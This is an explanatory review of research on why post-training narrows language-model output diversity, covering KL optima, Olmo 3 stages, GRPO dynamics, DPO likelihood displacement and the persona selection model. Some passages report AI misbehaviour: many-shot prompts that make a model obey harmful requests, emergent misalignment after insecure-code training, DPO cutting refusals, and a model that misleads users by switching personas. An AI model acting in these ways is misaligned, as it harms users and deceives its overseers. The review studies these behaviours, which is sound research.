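If α = 0.57, β = 0.05, and the training rewards are on the same scale as in the regression, the exponent without the correction is 12.4, which would eliminate nearly everything except the most common response. With the correction, the exponent for a 200-token response is 1.06. The two versions agree only for one-token responses. Because T varies between responses, the corrected optimum is no longer a single power of the reference distribution.

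Even a small exponent can produce a strong bias, because whole responses can differ enormously in probability. In the HelpSteer pairs, one standard deviation of typicality was about 0.6 units of log-probability per token. If a response has that advantage over its rival, fine-tuning at β = 0.05 multiplies the reference model's ratio of their probabilities by about 1,100.

The correction changes which kind of text benefits. The reference model is 14 times as likely to write rhyming verse as a prose poem. Suppose each poem is 200 tokens long and the two are equally predictable apart from the initial choice of form. The gap is then 0.013 units per token, and the bias multiplies the odds in favour of rhyming verse by only 1.16, whereas the uncorrected formula would multiply them by about 10¹³. A genre or an opinion therefore gains little from being common, but it gains a lot if the text that expresses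 it is easier to predict word by word, as stock phrases are. The HelpSteer result is better evidence that raters push models towards conventional wording than that they push out minority views.

### Where Olmo 3 lost its diversity

Raters' preferences cannot explain what happens before preference fine-tuning begins. Karouzos and colleagues traced the losses stage by stage in Olmo 3, whose developers released its intermediate versions. They compared 13 seven-billion-parameter versions, made up of the base model and three lines descended from it.

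The Think line reasons at length before answering. Its SFT used about 2.3 million answers from two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO on about 200,000 preference pairs followed, then RLVR on about 105,000 prompts. The Instruct line answers directly. It went through the same three stages, but its SFT examples came from a wider range of sources, including three generations of GPT models, and its DPO stage used about 260,000 pairs. The six RL-Zero models skipped SFT and DPO and went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, with rewards for mathematics, code, following instructions or a general mixture.

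Karouzos and colleagues tested all of them on 15 tasks, including summaries, programs, mathematics, stories and contested questions. They drew 16 answers per prompt at a temperature of 0.6 and scored the final answers without the reasoning. The table gives the change in semantic diversity at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity, averaged over the tasks.

| Line | SFT | DPO | RLVR | Diversity retained at the end |
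|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Think and Instruct used the same methods in the same order, so the methods alone cannot explain why the models lost variety at different stages. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the breadth of the data. Two teachers with similar training write similar answers, so a model that copies them has little variety left for DPO to remove. The Instruct model had more variety after SFT, and DPO then removed much of it. On one set of news articles, the semantic diversity of its summaries fell from 0.28 after SFT to 0.08 after DPO.

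The two lines differ in more than breadth, however. Instruct's SFT was the second round described earlier, which started from the Think model after SFT rather than from the base model, so the figure of 38% is the net result of a loss of 62 points and a gain of 24. Nobody trained the base model on the Instruct examples alone, so the comparison does not show how much diversity those examples would remove. The Instruct examples also left out the reasoning, included calls to external software and came from different teachers. Any of these differences could have contributed, and there is only one training run of each line. Karouzos and colleagues mostly write that the collapse "co-varies" with the data, which is the most the design can support, although their abstract says data composition determines it.

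The final levels of diversity are hard to reconcile with a simple version of this view, because Instruct had the broader examples but finished with slightly less diversity than Think. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the data affect when and how sharply diversity falls but not its final level, and that developers probably need different algorithms to change that level. This conclusion is also uncertain, because the later stages of the two lines had much in common, including preference pairs that drew on the same pool of prompts. Similar data late in training might therefore explain why the two finished so close together.

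The RL-Zero models, which had reinforcement learning without SFT and DPO before it, lost little variety partly because the training changed them less. They are therefore weaker evidence than they seem that reinforcement learning does little harm on its own. On grade-school mathematics problems, they were right on 50% to 61% of first attempts, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the finished Think model. An automatic judge preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time.

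### Answering without visible reasoning

The Think model's answers might be uniform because it reasons first. If the reasoning always leads to the same plan, the answers will be alike even if the model could give others. Karouzos and colleagues tested this by supplying an empty reasoning section, so that the model had to answer at once. They report that diversity did not recover on any task at any stage, and conclude that training had built the loss of diversity into the model's weights.

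Their own results for individual tasks don't fully support this. Removing reasoning from the finished Think model barely changed diversity on grade-school mathematics (0.051 with reasoning, 0.052 without) or on contested questions (0.091 and 0.102). It reduced diversity on one set of programming problems and raised it substantially on all three summarisation tasks.

| Summarisation task | Base model | Think, with reasoning | Think, without reasoning |
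|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts | 0.353 | 0.161 | 0.323 |
| CNN and Daily Mail articles | 0.279 | 0.091 | 0.220 |
| BBC articles | 0.451 | 0.092 | 0.167 |

The summaries also got worse without reasoning. On the Reddit posts, an automatic judge preferred the model's summary to the reference 38% of the time with reasoning and 12.5% without it. The extra variety may consist largely of poor summaries, which a raw diversity score counts as much as good ones. The experiment suggests that the format is not the cause for mathematics and contested questions, but it doesn't show whether the model could still produce good alternative summaries.

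### Changing only the variety of the examples

Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) tested the data explanation more cleanly in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* by changing only how varied the training examples were, while keeping the model, the method and the number of examples fixed. They started with two million synthetic short stories labelled by topic and author persona. From these they built training sets of about 200,000 stories each, with topics spread evenly over 5, 14 or 48 values, or personas over 8, 12 or 23. They applied ordinary SFT to a model with 2.5 billion parameters and had another model label the stories it wrote. Training on more varied stories produced more varied output.

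This is the most direct evidence for the second view, though it covers only SFT and short stories. It also suggests why, in Springer and colleagues' other experiments, models that predicted held-out fine-tuning data more accurately wrote less varied stories, and why adding more fine-tuning examples reduced variety further.

Model size may work in the same way. Among the published Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, larger base models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones, but larger assistants generally wrote less varied ones. Springer and colleagues suggest that larger models copy a narrow set of examples more closely. The published assistants had also been through preference fine-tuning, so this comparison cannot separate the effect of the examples from that of the raters.

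### When fine-tuning adds variety

If a model's outputs become as varied as its training examples, SFT on sufficiently varied examples should increase diversity. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, show that it can, and that some models are too varied before this fine-tuning. They measure diversity against a human population, whereas most other studies measure it against the base model.

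Their measure is the probability that two independent answers from the model to the same prompt match, divided by the probability that two people's answers match. A ratio of 1 means the model is as varied as the people it should imitate, a ratio of 2 means it has half as many effective choices, and a ratio below 1 means it is too varied. For long responses, a graded similarity score replaces exact matching.

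Skobelev and colleagues prove that the model's matching probability differs from the human one by at most the square root of KL(p ‖ q), where p is the human distribution and q the model's. SFT on human answers reduces this same divergence, so a model that fits the human distribution closely enough must also have roughly human variety. The guarantee is weak for long responses, because small errors at each token can easily add up to a divergence of 1. At that point the bound rules nothing out, since two probabilities can never differ by more than 1.

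In the main experiment, four small instruction-tuned models answered questions from three large opinion surveys, each time as a member of a described demographic group. Three of the models began with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After SFT on about 3,000 or more human answers, all four stayed within 10% of the human level on every survey. Their answers also moved closer to the respondents' answers. The median share of a model's probability that would have to move to match the respondents was between 32% and 76% before this training, and between 6% and 11% after training on the full data.

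Before fine-tuning, two of the four models wrote solutions to programming problems that were more varied in structure than accepted human solutions, and two wrote less varied ones. Fine-tuning on human solutions moved all four closer to the human level of variety.

More examples therefore reduced variety in Springer and colleagues' experiments and usually restored it in the survey experiments, as one would expect if SFT moves a model towards its data. Small datasets are an exception, because training on too few human answers can make a model less varied even when the answers themselves are varied. Qwen3.5-2B, the only survey model that started near the human level, rose to a ratio of 2.22 on one survey when trained on a small dataset, and returned to 0.99 only with much more data.

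Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, suggest that SFT might make a model's output less varied because a model trained on a small dataset learns the dominant patterns and neglects the rare ones, and because it forgets some of what it learned in pretraining. They propose a different loss function for SFT, which gives more weight to tokens the model still predicts poorly and discourages overconfidence. They report more varied output at similar quality across several models. Since the new loss changes the result without changing the examples, the data cannot be the whole explanation even for SFT.

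The convergence result also doesn't carry over to preference fine-tuning. Skobelev and colleagues point out that more comparisons bring a model closer to the optimum of the preference objective, which need not match the human distribution. Any gap between the two would persist even with unlimited data.

### Annotation-anchored training

Collecting examples as varied as the pretraining text is rarely practical. Springer and colleagues instead try to stop the model from learning the examples' narrow range of content. An example answer to "write a story" teaches a model how to respond to such a request, and it also teaches that stories are about, say, a kind girl in a cottage. If z stands for the content of a response (its topic, setting, characters and so on), the distribution they aim for is

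P(y | x) = Σ_z R(z | x) · Q(y | x, z)

The model should keep its choice of content (R) from pretraining and learn from the examples how to write a response with that content (Q).

To separate the two, they used another language model to write short tags for each passage of the pretraining text, such as a topic, a place or a named person. They placed the tags before each passage, so the model learned to predict tags from the preceding text and then write text that fits them. In SFT, tags describing the answer stood between the prompt and the answer, but the training loss almost entirely excluded them. The model therefore learned how to answer given the tags without learning which tags were common in the examples. When answering a prompt, it first generates tags and then an answer that matches them. One set of tags for a story beginning "Once upon a time" named Baghdad and a man called Mir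 Hussein.

Another model labelled each story on eight attributes, including genre, location and the main character's name. The figures are the average entropy of these labels, so higher figures mean more varied stories.

| Model | 0.6 billion parameters | 1 billion | 2.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, ordinary pretraining | 8.24 | 8.47 | 8.56 |
| Ordinary SFT | 6.86 | 6.64 | 6.88 |
| Annotation-anchored training | 7.87 | 7.67 | 8.30 |
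| Annotation-anchored, but answering without tags | 6.26 | 6.48 | 7.01 |

Springer and colleagues emphasise that the largest model recovered about 85% of the diversity that ordinary SFT removed. The one-billion-parameter model recovered 56%. Average accuracy on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning stayed within about 1.5 points of ordinary SFT. The variety had survived in the models' choice of tags. When the same models skipped the tags, their stories were about as uniform as those of the ordinary SFT models.

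The method takes a lot of compute because its full effect requires tags in pretraining. A one-billion-parameter model trained with the tags only during SFT scored 7.06, about two-fifths of the way from ordinary SFT to the full method. Tagging the pretraining text took about three days on a machine that pretrained the largest model in two days, but developers can reuse the tags for other models.

Springer and colleagues did not follow SFT with preference fine-tuning. A rater who compares two stories judges the subject and the writing together, so a reward model fitted to such judgements scores them together too. If raters prefer familiar subjects, reinforcement learning could narrow the choice of tags again unless developers kept the reward from affecting the tags.

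## Third view: the course of training decides

Several outcomes can score equally well on a training objective. Without a KL penalty, for example, the objective does not determine how often a model uses each correct method, and the training data may not either. On the third view, the course of training then determines which behaviour survives. The update rule amplifies small early advantages, some of them accidental, so a second run of the same training could preserve a different behaviour.

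### One step of reinforcement learning

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a common algorithm for RLVR. The model writes a group of responses to a prompt, often eight. Each response gets an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. GRPO makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

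Suppose a model solves a problem by method A in 50% of attempts, by method B in 10%, and fails in 40%. A group of eight attempts will contain no solution by B 43% of the time. If such a group has five solutions by A and three failures, each solution has an advantage of 0.77 and each failure −1.29. In a simplified model that stores one adjustable score per outcome, a moderate step changes the shares to 66% for A, 9% for B and 25% for failure. B's share fell, although B was as correct as A, because B never appeared in the group. If one of the five solutions had used B, four would still have raised A's score and only one would have raised B's.

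*Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) shows that if the base model already favoured a correct response, that response is more likely to gain probability and its gain is larger.

A mode with a probability of 1% is missing from 92% of groups of eight samples. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) describes such a mode as beyond recovery, because training almost never raises its probability while other modes keep growing. This holds in the simplified model, but in a real network, training on other prompts can still bring a rare mode back.

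### How the ratio between two modes evolves

Sinha and colleagues remove the sampling noise and ask what happens if every update equals its average. Their model has one adjustable score for each outcome, and an outcome's probability is proportional to the exponential of its score. If training follows the slope of the expected reward, the score of outcome i rises at the rate pᵢaᵢ, where pᵢ is its probability and aᵢ is its reward minus the current average reward. The logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities is the difference between their scores, so

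d/dt log( pᵢ / pⱼ ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

Two correct answers with the same reward have the same advantage, which stays positive as long as the model sometimes fails. The right-hand side is then positive whenever pᵢ is larger than pⱼ, so the more common answer's lead over the other keeps growing.

The equation can be solved for a small case in which method A starts at 30%, method B at 20%, and failure, treated as a single outcome, at 50%.

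| Failure rate | Method A | Method B | Ratio of A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (start) | 30% | 20% | 1.5 |
| 10% | 62% | 28% | 2.2 |
| 1% | 82% | 17% | 4.8 |
| 0.1% | 93% | 7% | 12.8 |

Method B gains probability at first, because it takes up some of what failures lose. It declines only when few failures are left. Complete collapse comes only in the limit, and progress towards it slows as failures become rare. In practice, GRPO often stops updating on problems the model has mastered, because when every response in a group is correct, the rewards don't differ.

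The paper's abstract attributes the ratio to the difference in reward, but the theorem uses probability times advantage. The distinction matters when rewards differ. Suppose a common answer has a probability of 60% and a reward of 0.9, a rare one has a probability of 10% and a reward of 1, and the rest have a reward of 0. The common answer's score rises more than four times as fast, although the rare answer is better. If the updates were exact, the rare answer would eventually recover, because the average reward would rise above 0.9 and make the common answer's advantage negative. With eight samples per prompt, the rare answer may stop being sampled long before that.

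Sinha and colleagues call collapse inevitable, but their proof covers only expected reward. A KL penalty adds a pull towards the reference model that the equation leaves out. *Beyond Mode-Seeking RL* (2026) is more cautious about a similar feedback loop in diffusion language models, which can reach the same text by filling it in along different paths. It argues that sampled updates tend to produce the loop, and explicitly does not claim a theorem that exact updates must always collapse.

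### Dividing by the probability

Sinha and colleagues propose dividing each outcome's reward by its current probability, which cancels the factor that favours common outcomes. Training then settles where probabilities are proportional to rewards, so equally good outcomes end up equally likely. The algorithm estimates the probability by counting how often the outcome appears in the group, and sets a minimum for this estimate so that rare outcomes don't get enormous rewards.

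They tested it on a grid where an agent could reach one goal by 35 routes and another by 7, for the same reward. With ordinary GRPO, the agent found both goals early in training but ended up going to the one with 35 routes almost every time, even with a bonus for randomness. With the correction, it visited both about equally often, though it still used only a few routes to each.

The team also trained Gemma-3 4B, a small open model, on puzzles with a known list of valid answers, such as all the causal graphs that fit a set of observations. The correction raised the share of valid answers that the model found over many samples from 16% to 44% for causal graphs, from 32% to 90% for three-dimensional structures and from 9.5% to 61% for logical expressions. Both methods used a KL penalty. The comparison doesn't include the model before training, so it shows that the update rule matters but not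 how many answers GRPO had removed.

The correction has two drawbacks. First, an answer with half the reward of the best one should appear half as often, which is far too often for a bad answer. Second, it requires a way to identify when two responses are the same. If a model writes sixteen differently worded essays, each counts as a separate outcome with a frequency of one in sixteen, and the correction multiplies every reward by the same number. To avoid this, the essays would first have to be sorted into modes.

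### Starting from a tie

If the mode that is most common at the start always comes to dominate, the starting distribution decides the result and training only exaggerates it. Lochab and colleagues separated the effects of the starting distribution and training in a simulation with twenty possible outputs, three of them correct. They ran GRPO without a KL penalty five times from each of three starting points.

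When the three correct outputs had starting probabilities in the ratio 4:2:1, or even 1.5:1.2:1, the most common one took over in all five runs. When the starting probabilities were equal, a single output still took over in every run. One output did so in three runs, and the other two did so in one run each. The three outputs also had equal rewards, so chance in sampling must have determined which one took over.

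Lochab and colleagues compare the process to Pólya's urn, in which someone repeatedly draws a ball and returns it with another of the same colour. Early draws have a lasting effect there too, but the classical urn settles at a random mixture of colours. In policy-gradient training, a common mode grows by a larger percentage than a rare one, so the gap keeps widening.

Their remedy adds a penalty for uneven probabilities among the correct answers. On competition mathematics, it raised the average share of mathematical expressions that were unique to one correct solution from 0.182 to 0.215. A general bonus for randomness did not help, and in the simulation it moved probability to both wrong answers and rare correct ones.

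### Three formats for the same problems

The most informative experiment with language models comes from Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*. Most studies start from models whose pretraining data are secret, so nobody can tell where an amplified behaviour came from. This team pretrained its own models from scratch, with 150 million and one billion parameters, on mathematical text mixed with up to three sets of solved problems:

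- TinyGSM, 12.3 million problems solved by a short Python function
- OpenMathInstruct1, 1.8 million problems solved by code between special tags
- OpenMathInstruct2, 14 million problems solved in ordinary prose

Each set has its own format, so a program can identify which set's format an answer uses. Zhao and colleagues then trained the models by RLVR on grade-school word problems, with no SFT in between. The main runs used proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older algorithm related to GRPO, with a KL weight of 0.001.

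| Parameters | Solved problems in pretraining | Before reinforcement learning | Format that took over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | All three sets | Mixed | Python function |
| 150 million | TinyGSM, and OpenMathInstruct1 repeated 4 times | 28% Python function, 62% tagged code | Python function |
| 150 million | TinyGSM, and OpenMathInstruct1 repeated 8 times | Similar shares, Python function more accurate | Tagged code |
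| 1 billion | All three sets | Prose rarest, Python function more accurate | Prose |

In the small model trained on all three sets, the Python function format displaced the others within the first pass through the problems, and accuracy rose fastest during that pass. Pass@64 fell slightly by the end. In most runs, the format that was most accurate at the start displaced the others, even when it was less common, as in the second row.

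The third row is the exception. Doubling the amount of tagged code in pretraining hardly changed how often the model used each format, but the less accurate format became dominant instead of the more accurate one. Accuracy fell further near the end of training and finished lower than in the second row.

Neither the optimum nor the starting shares explain that run. With a KL weight this small, the optimum is close to the reference model with its wrong answers removed. If both formats are equally accurate on a problem, shares of 28% and 62% become 31% and 69%. A less accurate format should therefore keep at most about 69% of the answers, but after training the model used tagged code almost exclusively. Training also went past the optimum in the second row. The optimum there would give the Python function even 95% of the answers only if it had been right about 42 times as often as tagged code.

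The equation from Sinha and colleagues doesn't easily explain the third row either. If we treat each format as one outcome and count the remaining 10% of answers as always wrong, the more common format pulls ahead only if its accuracy is at least 92% of the other's. A model may also improve faster in one format than in another, which its initial accuracy doesn't show. The data clearly mattered, since more tagged code changed which format won, but they affected the outcome through something that the model's initial answers didn't show.

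Model size also affected which format came to dominate. A one-billion-parameter model pretrained on all three sets ended up writing prose, though prose had been its rarest format and not its most accurate. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the larger model was better at solving problems in natural language, while the small one relied on simple code. The larger models also finished with higher accuracy, so prose may have been the format with the most room to improve.

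### The penalty and the algorithm

Raising the KL weight from 0.001 to 0.01 preserved some prose answers in the 150-million-parameter model and left its single-attempt accuracy about the same. Removing the KL penalty gave much the same result as a weight of 0.001.

The first of these results is hard to explain by a difference in the optimum. At the optimum, a penalty weight of 0.01 multiplies the odds of a correct answer against a wrong one by e¹⁰⁰, and a weight of 0.001 multiplies them by e¹⁰⁰⁰. Either factor removes almost every wrong answer, so the two optima are nearly identical. The heavier penalty must have preserved the prose by changing how training proceeded.

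GRPO also converged on one format, but less steadily. In one run, the model was shifting towards prose, then switched to the Python function as its accuracy briefly collapsed. Raising the KL weight to 0.01 preserved the other formats under PPO but not under GRPO.

A third method, expert iteration, produced only a mild preference for one format. It samples 64 solutions to each problem, keeps the correct ones, removes duplicates and runs SFT on the rest. Each round restarts from the base model, which Zhao and colleagues think is why the preference grew so slowly. Removing duplicates probably also slowed it, since a solution that appears thirty times then counts once. Expert iteration was also less effective, leaving one small model below 45% accuracy after three rounds, whereas the same model reached 60% with PPO.

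### When DPO lowers a response

DPO doesn't sample from the model, so it has no loop in which common responses get more updates. But training can still raise the probability of responses that nobody chose, because the loss depends only on the gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses. If the preferred response becomes half as likely and the rejected one a tenth as likely, the gap widens and the loss falls. The lost probability moves to other responses, and the loss doesn't specify which ones.

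Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. Each of their training runs used a single prompt, which asked whether the model agreed with a statement and took a one-word answer. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten prompts, and "Yes" became much more likely.

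Training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" can instead make "Yes" more likely, because of how the model scores words. It summarises the text so far as a vector (a list of numbers) and compares this with a vector for each possible next word. The training moves the summary in the direction of the difference between the vectors for "No" and "Never". Whatever the two words share, such as negation, largely cancels out, and moving in the remaining direction can raise the score of "Yes" more than that of either word.

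The same thing happened with refusals. Razin and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write two responses to each of a set of unsafe requests, then trained it with DPO to prefer refusals. In more than 70% of the pairs, both responses were already refusals, and a reward model chose between them. Training lowered the refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%. The rate also dropped when they trained only on pairs of two refusals.

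The data still mattered, because Razin and colleagues prevented the drop by keeping only the 5% of pairs whose responses differed most in the model's internal representation. Whether a behaviour survived depended on how the pairs interacted with that representation, but someone reading the dataset would have seen only a preference for refusing.

*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) describes a related mechanism, the squeezing effect. Suppose four possible next words have probabilities of 60%, 25%, 14.9% and 0.1%, and training pushes down the last. The standard update lowers that word's score and raises each of the other words' scores in proportion to their current probabilities. One large step gives 68.9%, 20.2%, 10.9% and 0.02%. The most likely word gains almost nine percentage points, and almost all of that comes from the two middle words, since the last word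 started at only 0.1%.

If the preferred response used the same four words at the same position, the upward push on its word would cancel these side effects. But long responses usually diverge after a few words, and each push then acts in a different context. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* uses the squeezing effect to explain why running DPO for too long makes even the preferred responses less likely. According to *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that also process images, the effect occurs when the model already gave the rejected response a low probability. A developer who keeps training against a behaviour that has nearly disappeared may therefore be reducing the variety of the model's other behaviour.

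### Random and wrong rewards

If the course of training can determine by itself which behaviours survive, it should do so even when the rewards contain no information. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialised in mathematics, with several kinds of reward and measured its accuracy on a standard set of 500 problems. Accuracy rose by 29.1 percentage points when they rewarded correct answers, by 24.1 points when they rewarded answers that matched a wrong label, and by 21.4 points when they rewarded answers at random.

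Before training, the model wrote Python code as part of its reasoning, without running it, in about 65% of its answers. After training, it did so in more than 90%, even with uninformative rewards. Answers with code were more often correct, so writing code more often raised accuracy. The same rewards often failed to help Llama and OLMo models, which did not have this useful habit.

Shao and colleagues trace the gains from random rewards to clipping, a safeguard in GRPO and PPO that limits how far one update can change a token's probability. The limit is relative, typically 20%, so a token with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2% before the limit applies, while one at 90% can rise to 100%. Clipping therefore limits increases for rare tokens more often. Without clipping, random rewards should have no effect on average, because every response is equally likely to be rewarded. When the team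 disabled clipping, the gains disappeared.

### Equal rewards as a test

If training reaches the optimum of an objective with a KL penalty, as the first view holds, two modes with equal rewards keep the proportions they had in the reference model. If the course of training decides the outcome, the more common mode usually gains, and if both start equally common, which one gains varies between runs.

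Much of the evidence for the second prediction comes from training without a penalty, as in the simulation by Lochab and colleagues. The first view predicts no particular proportions for such training, so a fair test needs a penalty. The experiment with Qwen2.5-3B and the digits 1 and 2 used one, and in nearly every run the model ended up producing only one of the two digits.

Zhao and colleagues also observed a choice between equally rewarded options in a more natural setting, with a small model pretrained only on Python functions. At first the model used either of two kinds of quotation mark around the comment at the top of each function, but it settled on one during training. Python accepts both, so the reward could not have favoured either.

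The standard KL penalty is averaged over the model's own responses, so its effect on a mode is weighted by how often the model produces that mode. The penalty can slow the decline of a mode that still appears in the samples, but it does little to restore one that has disappeared from them.

The main evidence against this view is that reinforcement learning often narrows a model only slightly. The Olmo 3 models that skipped SFT and DPO, for example, lost little semantic diversity. But they had changed little in other respects too, and the feedback loop takes time to build up. A measure of semantic diversity could also miss the kind of narrowing that Zhao and colleagues found, since two solutions to the same problem can be close in meaning even when one is code and the other is prose.

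## Fourth view: the other personas remain

The objective, the data and the course of training help explain why one kind of answer comes to dominate, but not what happens to the others. On the fourth view, the other kinds of answer come from characters that the model can still play, although it now usually answers as the Assistant. The rancher would then pass the test of survival on request but not the test of survival by default.

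### Selecting a character

In February 2026, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave this idea, which they credit to several earlier writers, the name persona selection model. A persona in their sense is any character the model can simulate, whether a real person, a fictional one or an AI system. Pretraining gives the model a probability distribution over such characters, and post-training updates it. Each training example, a prompt x with an answer y, counts as evidence about who the Assistant is. Characters who would have given that answer gain probability, and the rest lose it. In symbols, for a character c,

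P(c | examples) ∝ P(c) · P(y₁ | x₁, c) · P(y₂ | x₂, c) · …

After fine-tuning, the model still has a distribution over personas, and the user's prompt updates it again. Marks and colleagues use this to explain why a long prompt full of examples in which the Assistant obeys harmful requests can make a model obey the next one. Suppose that after training the odds are a million to one against a character who obeys every request, and that each example is ten times as likely under that character as under the usual Assistant. Six examples make the two equally likely, and nine make the obedient character a thousand times as likely as the usual Assistant.

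The first view's formula for the optimum has a similar structure. If the reference model's answers come from a mixture of characters, the optimum's answers do too. Training multiplies each character's share by the average of exp(r/β) over that character's answers, then rescales the shares to sum to one. If a helpful character writes a tenth of the reference model's answers, and those answers score 0.3 higher than the other characters' answers, its share at β = 0.05 rises to 98%.

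The formula treats each prompt separately, so selecting a character on coding questions implies nothing about which character will answer history questions. But the persona selection model predicts that the selection carries over, because the same Assistant answers both.

### Evidence from behaviour

Some experiments support this prediction. Betley and colleagues, whose work Marks and colleagues cite, trained a model to use archaic names for birds. The model then answered unrelated questions as if it were living in the 19th century, saying for example that the United States has 38 states. The training examples didn't mention states, but a person who uses those bird names probably lived at that time. Marks and colleagues give the same kind of explanation for emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow fault such as insecure code makes a model broadly malicious.

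A commenter on the post by Marks and colleagues objected that the theory could have explained the opposite result equally well. Most people who write insecure code are careless rather than malicious, so a model that stayed harmless would also have fit the theory. One of the post's three writers replied that the training examples look deliberate, and that bird names from the 19th century could hardly have pointed to the present. The commenter conceded that the bird names were harder to dismiss, but still wanted predictions made in advance. The request is reasonable, since most of the evidence is results that were already known when the theory was used to explain them.

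*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) bases a training method on the theory. A generator writes short first-person moral reflections in the voice of one intended character, and the developers insert them throughout the pretraining documents. Each reflection follows the same marker that later introduces the assistant's turn. Post-training then only has to attach the assistant to a character the model already has.

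Traces of other characters also appear in ordinary answers. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote of "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Another Claude model, running a vending machine business, told a customer it was wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Marks and colleagues attribute such remarks to the human characters the model draws on when it simulates the Assistant. These habits survive by default, but only as small lapses in an otherwise consistent voice.

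### Outside the conversation format

Post-training mostly teaches a model to write the assistant's turn in a conversation. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the prompt "Please write me a poem about cats" without conversation formatting. The model treated the prompt as part of a programmer's notebook file and completed the file, much as a base model might. The ability to continue ordinary documents therefore survives post-training, and a change of format can be enough to bring it out.

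However, some of the Assistant's traits also appear outside its own turn. In another test, the model had to complete a user message by giving the result of a coin flip that would decide its next task, either a probability puzzle (heads) or a program for poisoning a city's water supply (tails). Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variants of the test, its base model typically gave each side about 50%. When Sonnet 4.5 received the start of a document with instructions for making anthrax, it always changed the subject, even though the text contained no assistant.

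Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's traits may leak into all the text a model generates, or into every character it plays. If so, a character can survive post-training in altered form. A villain written by the post-trained model may share some of the Assistant's preferences, and a user who compared it only with the Assistant would not notice the change from the pretrained model's version.

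### Evidence from inside the model

Researchers can decompose a model's activations into features, each of which responds to a recognisable concept. Tools fitted to a base model for this purpose usually still work on its post-trained version. One feature in Claude Opus 4.5 is active both when the model withholds information and in stories about people who conceal their thoughts. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that a simple classifier that reads activations detects emotional content as accurately in base models as in instruction-tuned ones, although post-training changes how the model arranges the information.

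Post-training does add some features, such as ones for refusing requests. Marks and colleagues report that Minder and colleagues put the share of added features at under 1% in the setting they studied. But features inherited from pretraining may be easier to interpret, which would lead researchers to overestimate how common inherited features are. A feature for concealment is also much less than a character who can hold a conversation, so this evidence suggests but does not demonstrate that other personas are recoverable.

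### Does anything besides the persona drive behaviour?

Marks and colleagues leave open how much of an assistant's behaviour its persona explains. At one extreme, the network is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no goals of its own. At the other, which researchers call the shoggoth view after a fictional monster, the network has alien goals and uses the Assistant as a mask.

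An intermediate possibility is that post-training creates a simple mechanism for switching between characters. Suppose a base model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers then train it to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn a version of Alice who lies, or it could switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. If it switches, neither character lies, but the system as a whole misleads the user. Bob would remain part of the model's default behaviour, because he would answer some ordinary questions without anyone asking for him.

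Marks and colleagues give two reasons to expect the persona to explain most behaviour. Post-training may teach a model little new, and adapting an existing character is an easier way to fit the training data than building new goals from nothing. They cite Donoway and colleagues as evidence against the first reason, because small models in that study seemed to acquire abilities from scratch when trained on hard chess puzzles. Marks and colleagues think that much more reinforcement learning could make the persona a less complete explanation, though they had not noticed this happening in 2025. *I’m Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, a blog post, argues that the theory already describes current models incompletely.

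### The Assistant Axis

If the Assistant is one character among many, researchers should be able to locate it among the others inside the network. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Assistant Axis* for three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They gave each model 275 roles, from consultant and gamer to ghost and hive. Each role had five system prompts (standing instructions placed before a conversation), and the model answered 240 questions under each prompt. Another model judged whether each of the role's 1,200 answers played it fully, partly or not at all.

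For each role, the researchers then averaged the model's activations over the answers that played it fully, and separately over those that played it partly, to get vectors for the role. They used principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to find the directions along which these vectors differed most. In all three models, the main direction ran from characters such as bards and ghosts to ones such as reviewers and consultants. The default Assistant was almost at the consultants' end of this direction, but nearer the middle of the others.

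The Assistant Axis is the average activation when the model answers as itself minus the average over the fully played roles. Steering means adding a multiple of this vector to the activations while the model writes, which moves it towards the Assistant, or subtracting one, which moves it away. When Qwen was prompted to be an economist and asked where it came from, it normally answered that Alibaba had developed it. After steering away from the Assistant, it answered that it had been born in São Paulo. Stronger steering made Llama and Gemma write in a mystical, poetic style.

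The roles survive on request, because ordinary system prompts brought them out. The models yielded between 377 and 463 usable vectors out of a possible 550, so some roles did not appear at both levels. The judge checked only whether a role was recognisable, so this experiment would not detect it if a post-trained model's pirate were less convincing or less varied than the base model's.

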